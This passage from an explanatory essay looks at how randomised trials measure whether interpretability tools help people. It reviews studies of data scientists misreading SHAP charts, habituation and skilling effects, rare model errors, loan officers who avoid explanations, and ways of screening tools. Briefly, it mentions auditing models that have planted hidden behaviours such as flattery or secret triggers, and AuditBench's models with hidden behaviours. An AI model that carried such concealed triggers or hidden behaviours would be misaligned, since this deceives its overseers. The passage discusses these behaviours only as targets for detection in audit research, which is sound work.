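In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use a tool to examine a model that predicted whether a person had a high income. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input feature so that people can read each feature's effect from a chart. Five used SHAP on a different model of about the same accuracy. All 11 got a printed tutorial.

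The task contained six problems of the kind that data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For example, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate a common way of filling in missing data. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at 38, which appeared as a spike in the chart. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd. One who saw the spike wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

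Participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a success. Four of the problems were faults in the data, and by the paper's counts participants found an average of one of these. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, randomly assigning each to one of the two tools. Participants saw either the real charts or, also at random, charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked like the most important. People with the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they found the explanations about as reasonable as people with the real charts did, and were about as willing to deploy the model. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed.

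Neither study had an arm without a tool, so they don't measure uplift. But they suggest that a null result in a trial of SHAP could come from people misreading the charts rather than a fault in the tool.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest training participants or selecting people who already have the skill. A printed tutorial was not enough for Kaur and colleagues' data scientists, so the training would have to be longer, and it can easily take more hours than the trial itself. In the example with 63 people per arm, 50 decisions at a minute each take about 105 hours across both arms. Ten hours of training for everyone would add 1,260 hours. The control arm needs the training too, because a course on how the model works might improve people's decisions even if they never see the tool. The result would then apply to trained users, who may be rare.

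An easier measure is to test people's skill before assigning them to an arm. The 2026 guidelines recommend this and, for trials with fewer than 500 participants, randomising within each skill level so that every arm gets a similar mix. This prevents a tool from looking good just because its arm happened to get more experts, but it doesn't make the participants more skilled.

### Effects that change with use

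People also learn during a trial. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people assisted by algorithms and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes over repeated use. They also separated several effects that a single average combines.

The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when someone gets the algorithm's help for the first time. The habituation effect is the further difference between someone who has had help on every case so far and someone getting it for the first time at the same point in the trial. Together they make up the global effect, which compares always having help with never having it:

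global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

A negative immediate effect with a positive habituation effect suggests that people need practice before the tool helps them. The opposite pattern suggests that they gradually stop checking the advice, or tire of it and ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the algorithm's help with people who never had it. A negative skilling effect means that using the algorithm has weakened people's own ability.

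These effects can badly distort a trial that decides at random, case by case, whether the person sees the tool. Suppose that having the tool changes an analyst's accuracy by

4 points − 8 points × (share of her earlier cases on which she had the tool)

because she slowly becomes careless. If her employer gives her the tool for every case, she will soon be four points less accurate than without it. In the trial she has it for only about half her cases, so the two terms cancel and the researchers report no effect. The error can also go the other way. If practice helps, and the change is 2 points plus 8 times the same share, the tool is worth ten points in daily use but the trial shows six. Wang and Baiocchi prove that the simple average from this design is always biased when outcomes steadily improve or worsen with exposure.

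In the proposed "stepped double wedge" design, some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it partway through, and others lose it partway through. Comparing new users with long-standing ones at the same point in the trial gives the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just lost the tool with those who never had it gives the skilling effect.

This takes more people. A trial with five periods has ten schedules (always having the tool, never having it, four starting points and four stopping points), so it needs at least ten people, and there were only three fraud analysts. With T periods there are 2T schedules, so a trial that treated each of 50 decisions as a separate period would need at least 100 people. Grouping the decisions into a few blocks would presumably reduce that number, but would make changes within each block harder to see. The design also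 estimates the global effect less precisely than one in which each person either always or never has the tool, because people who switch contribute to that estimate only until they switch. Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering the simpler design when few decision-makers are available.

It is unclear how often habituation is large enough to matter. Wang and Baiocchi cite an earlier team that looked for carry-over between a judge's decisions in a field experiment and found none, but acknowledged that its test may have been too weak. There is good reason to expect some carry-over with interpretability tools. One of the fraud analysts, for example, expected to speed up after coming to trust the explanations, but a short trial cannot confirm this.

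### Failures too rare to count

People most need an explanation when the model is wrong, which is rare for a good model. Suppose people catch half of a model's errors without a tool and 65% with it. By the same formula as before, a trial would need about 167 errors in each arm, even if every decision were independent. The circuit-board AI misjudged five boards in 200, so a trial at that error rate would need almost 6,700 boards per arm. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 outputs, it would need more than 1.6 million outputs per arm.

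Researchers can instead select cases so that errors are common. But people who encounter an error every few minutes may become more vigilant than they would be at work, or misjudge how much to trust the model. The unrealistic fraud rate in the first fraud trial raised a similar worry.

Some failures also have no known correct answer to score participants against, so researchers plant flaws for auditors to find. But a trial with a planted flaw tests a tool on only that kind of flaw. A tool that doesn't help auditors find a planted habit of flattery might still help them find a secret trigger. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees makes a similar point about misuse studies, which have to restrict participants to a few routes to a harmful goal. Finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

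Scoring each stage of a long task can get more information out of each audit. Researchers could record whether an auditor noticed the relevant feature, formed the right hypothesis and confirmed it, instead of only whether she named the flaw. But scores for the early stages are proxy measures, and a tool may help people notice features without helping them find flaws.

### Explanations that people choose not to see

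Trials usually show the explanation on the screen, but in daily use people may have to click a button to see it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option.

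The explanation could show that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white. Participants who saw this were more likely to overrule the recommendation that would have made the most money. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they were more eager to see the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. This gap nearly vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, so participants were apparently avoiding information about discrimination rather than extra information in general.

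A second experiment removed the question of fairness. The AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and participants could pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the AI had based the label on the gap, the label was probably wrong. But the amount participants were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenter led them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%. People may skip explanations that would improve their decisions, even when they have no uncomfortable truth to avoid.

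When participants skip the explanations, a trial needs many more people. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85% for those who read it, but only 45% do, the average in that arm rises only to 82.25%. Detecting this takes about 330 people per arm instead of 63. Researchers can log who opened the explanation and divide the average effect by the share who did, which recovers the five points if having the button changes nothing for the others. The guidelines recommend an analysis of this kind as a check on the main result, but it doesn't recover the lost precision.

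Showing everyone the explanation avoids the problem, but the trial then only measures how much explanations help when people have to see them. That is useful to an employer who intends to require them. Chan told Harvard Business Review that firms can't leave explainability entirely to individual choice when people's incentives favour wilful blindness. If a trial makes the explanation optional, its participants should have incentives like those of the real job, because people paid a flat fee might open explanations that a loan officer on commission would avoid.

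### Spending trials where they count

Researchers can't test every tool on people, so they need to choose which ones to test. AIhub describes a sequence starting with general checks that take few resources, then simulated users trained for the particular task, and finally real users. Suppose researchers have 20 tools, four of which really help, and an initial screen passes 80% of the useful tools and 30% of the useless ones. On average, about eight tools would reach the trial, three of them useful. With 63 people per arm and a shared no-tool arm, the trial would need 567 people instead of the 1,323 needed to test all 20 tools.

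Screening tools before a trial risks discarding a useful one, which nobody is likely to test again. How often that happens depends on whether the screen ranks tools as a trial would, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' study, results from simulated users matched those from people fairly well when gains were large, but Buçinca and colleagues' prediction task would not have shown which explanation left people vulnerable to the AI's mistakes. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees would also use AI agents to pilot the trial itself, since this may reveal a badly designed task before researchers pay anyone to attempt it.

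A screen should include methods that don't explain the model. In the work on matching papers to reviewers, the researchers highlighted similar passages in the submission and the reviewer's profile, regardless of which passages the matching model had used. This helped people more than the standard explanation methods or the model's score alone. A trial that compared only explanation methods would have missed the best option.

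Each team currently designs its own cases, scoring rules and software. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expect large savings if several organisations contribute to a shared library of tasks. AuditBench's 56 models with hidden behaviours could be the start of such a library for audits. However, researchers might settle on tasks that are easy to score, and developers might then tune their tools to those tasks. A library would also need new cases regularly, because participants can't be retested on cases whose answers they have seen.

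Phased rollouts can provide real users at little extra cost. A company often can't give everyone a new tool at once, so some offices get it weeks before others. If the company randomises the order, the rollout becomes a trial of professionals working on their own cases. If practical limits such as installation schedules set the order, the comparison may still be fair, but it won't be if the keenest teams go first. Because offices differ, ten offices with 50 analysts each provide much less information than 500 independent analysts. The company also has to agree to the delay and to publication, and it will normally test only the tool it has already decided to buy.

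The 2026 guidelines instead focus on making each trial more trustworthy. Besides the points above, they recommend fixing the model version, logging what participants do, checking that graders agree, reporting any harms and sharing the data. They also include a template for stating results, in which the researcher names the population, task, comparison, effect size and study period, and says that any broader claim needs more evidence.

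The paper acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet these demands. It offers no reduced version, because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another, but proposes templates, training and sample-size calculators to make the demands easier to meet. No one has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Applied strictly, they could rule out most trials with scarce experts. A trial of three fraud analysts will never meet a 0.5% threshold for a modest effect, but it may still be the best evidence available about them.

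The most useful guideline for small trials may be to report averages, standard deviations and group sizes so that others can combine the results. This takes almost no effort, but Haag had to exclude eight reports because they lacked a standard deviation. Ten trials of 110 people each could together detect an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 for one alone. However, they would have to test nearly the same tool on nearly the same task, and few teams currently do.
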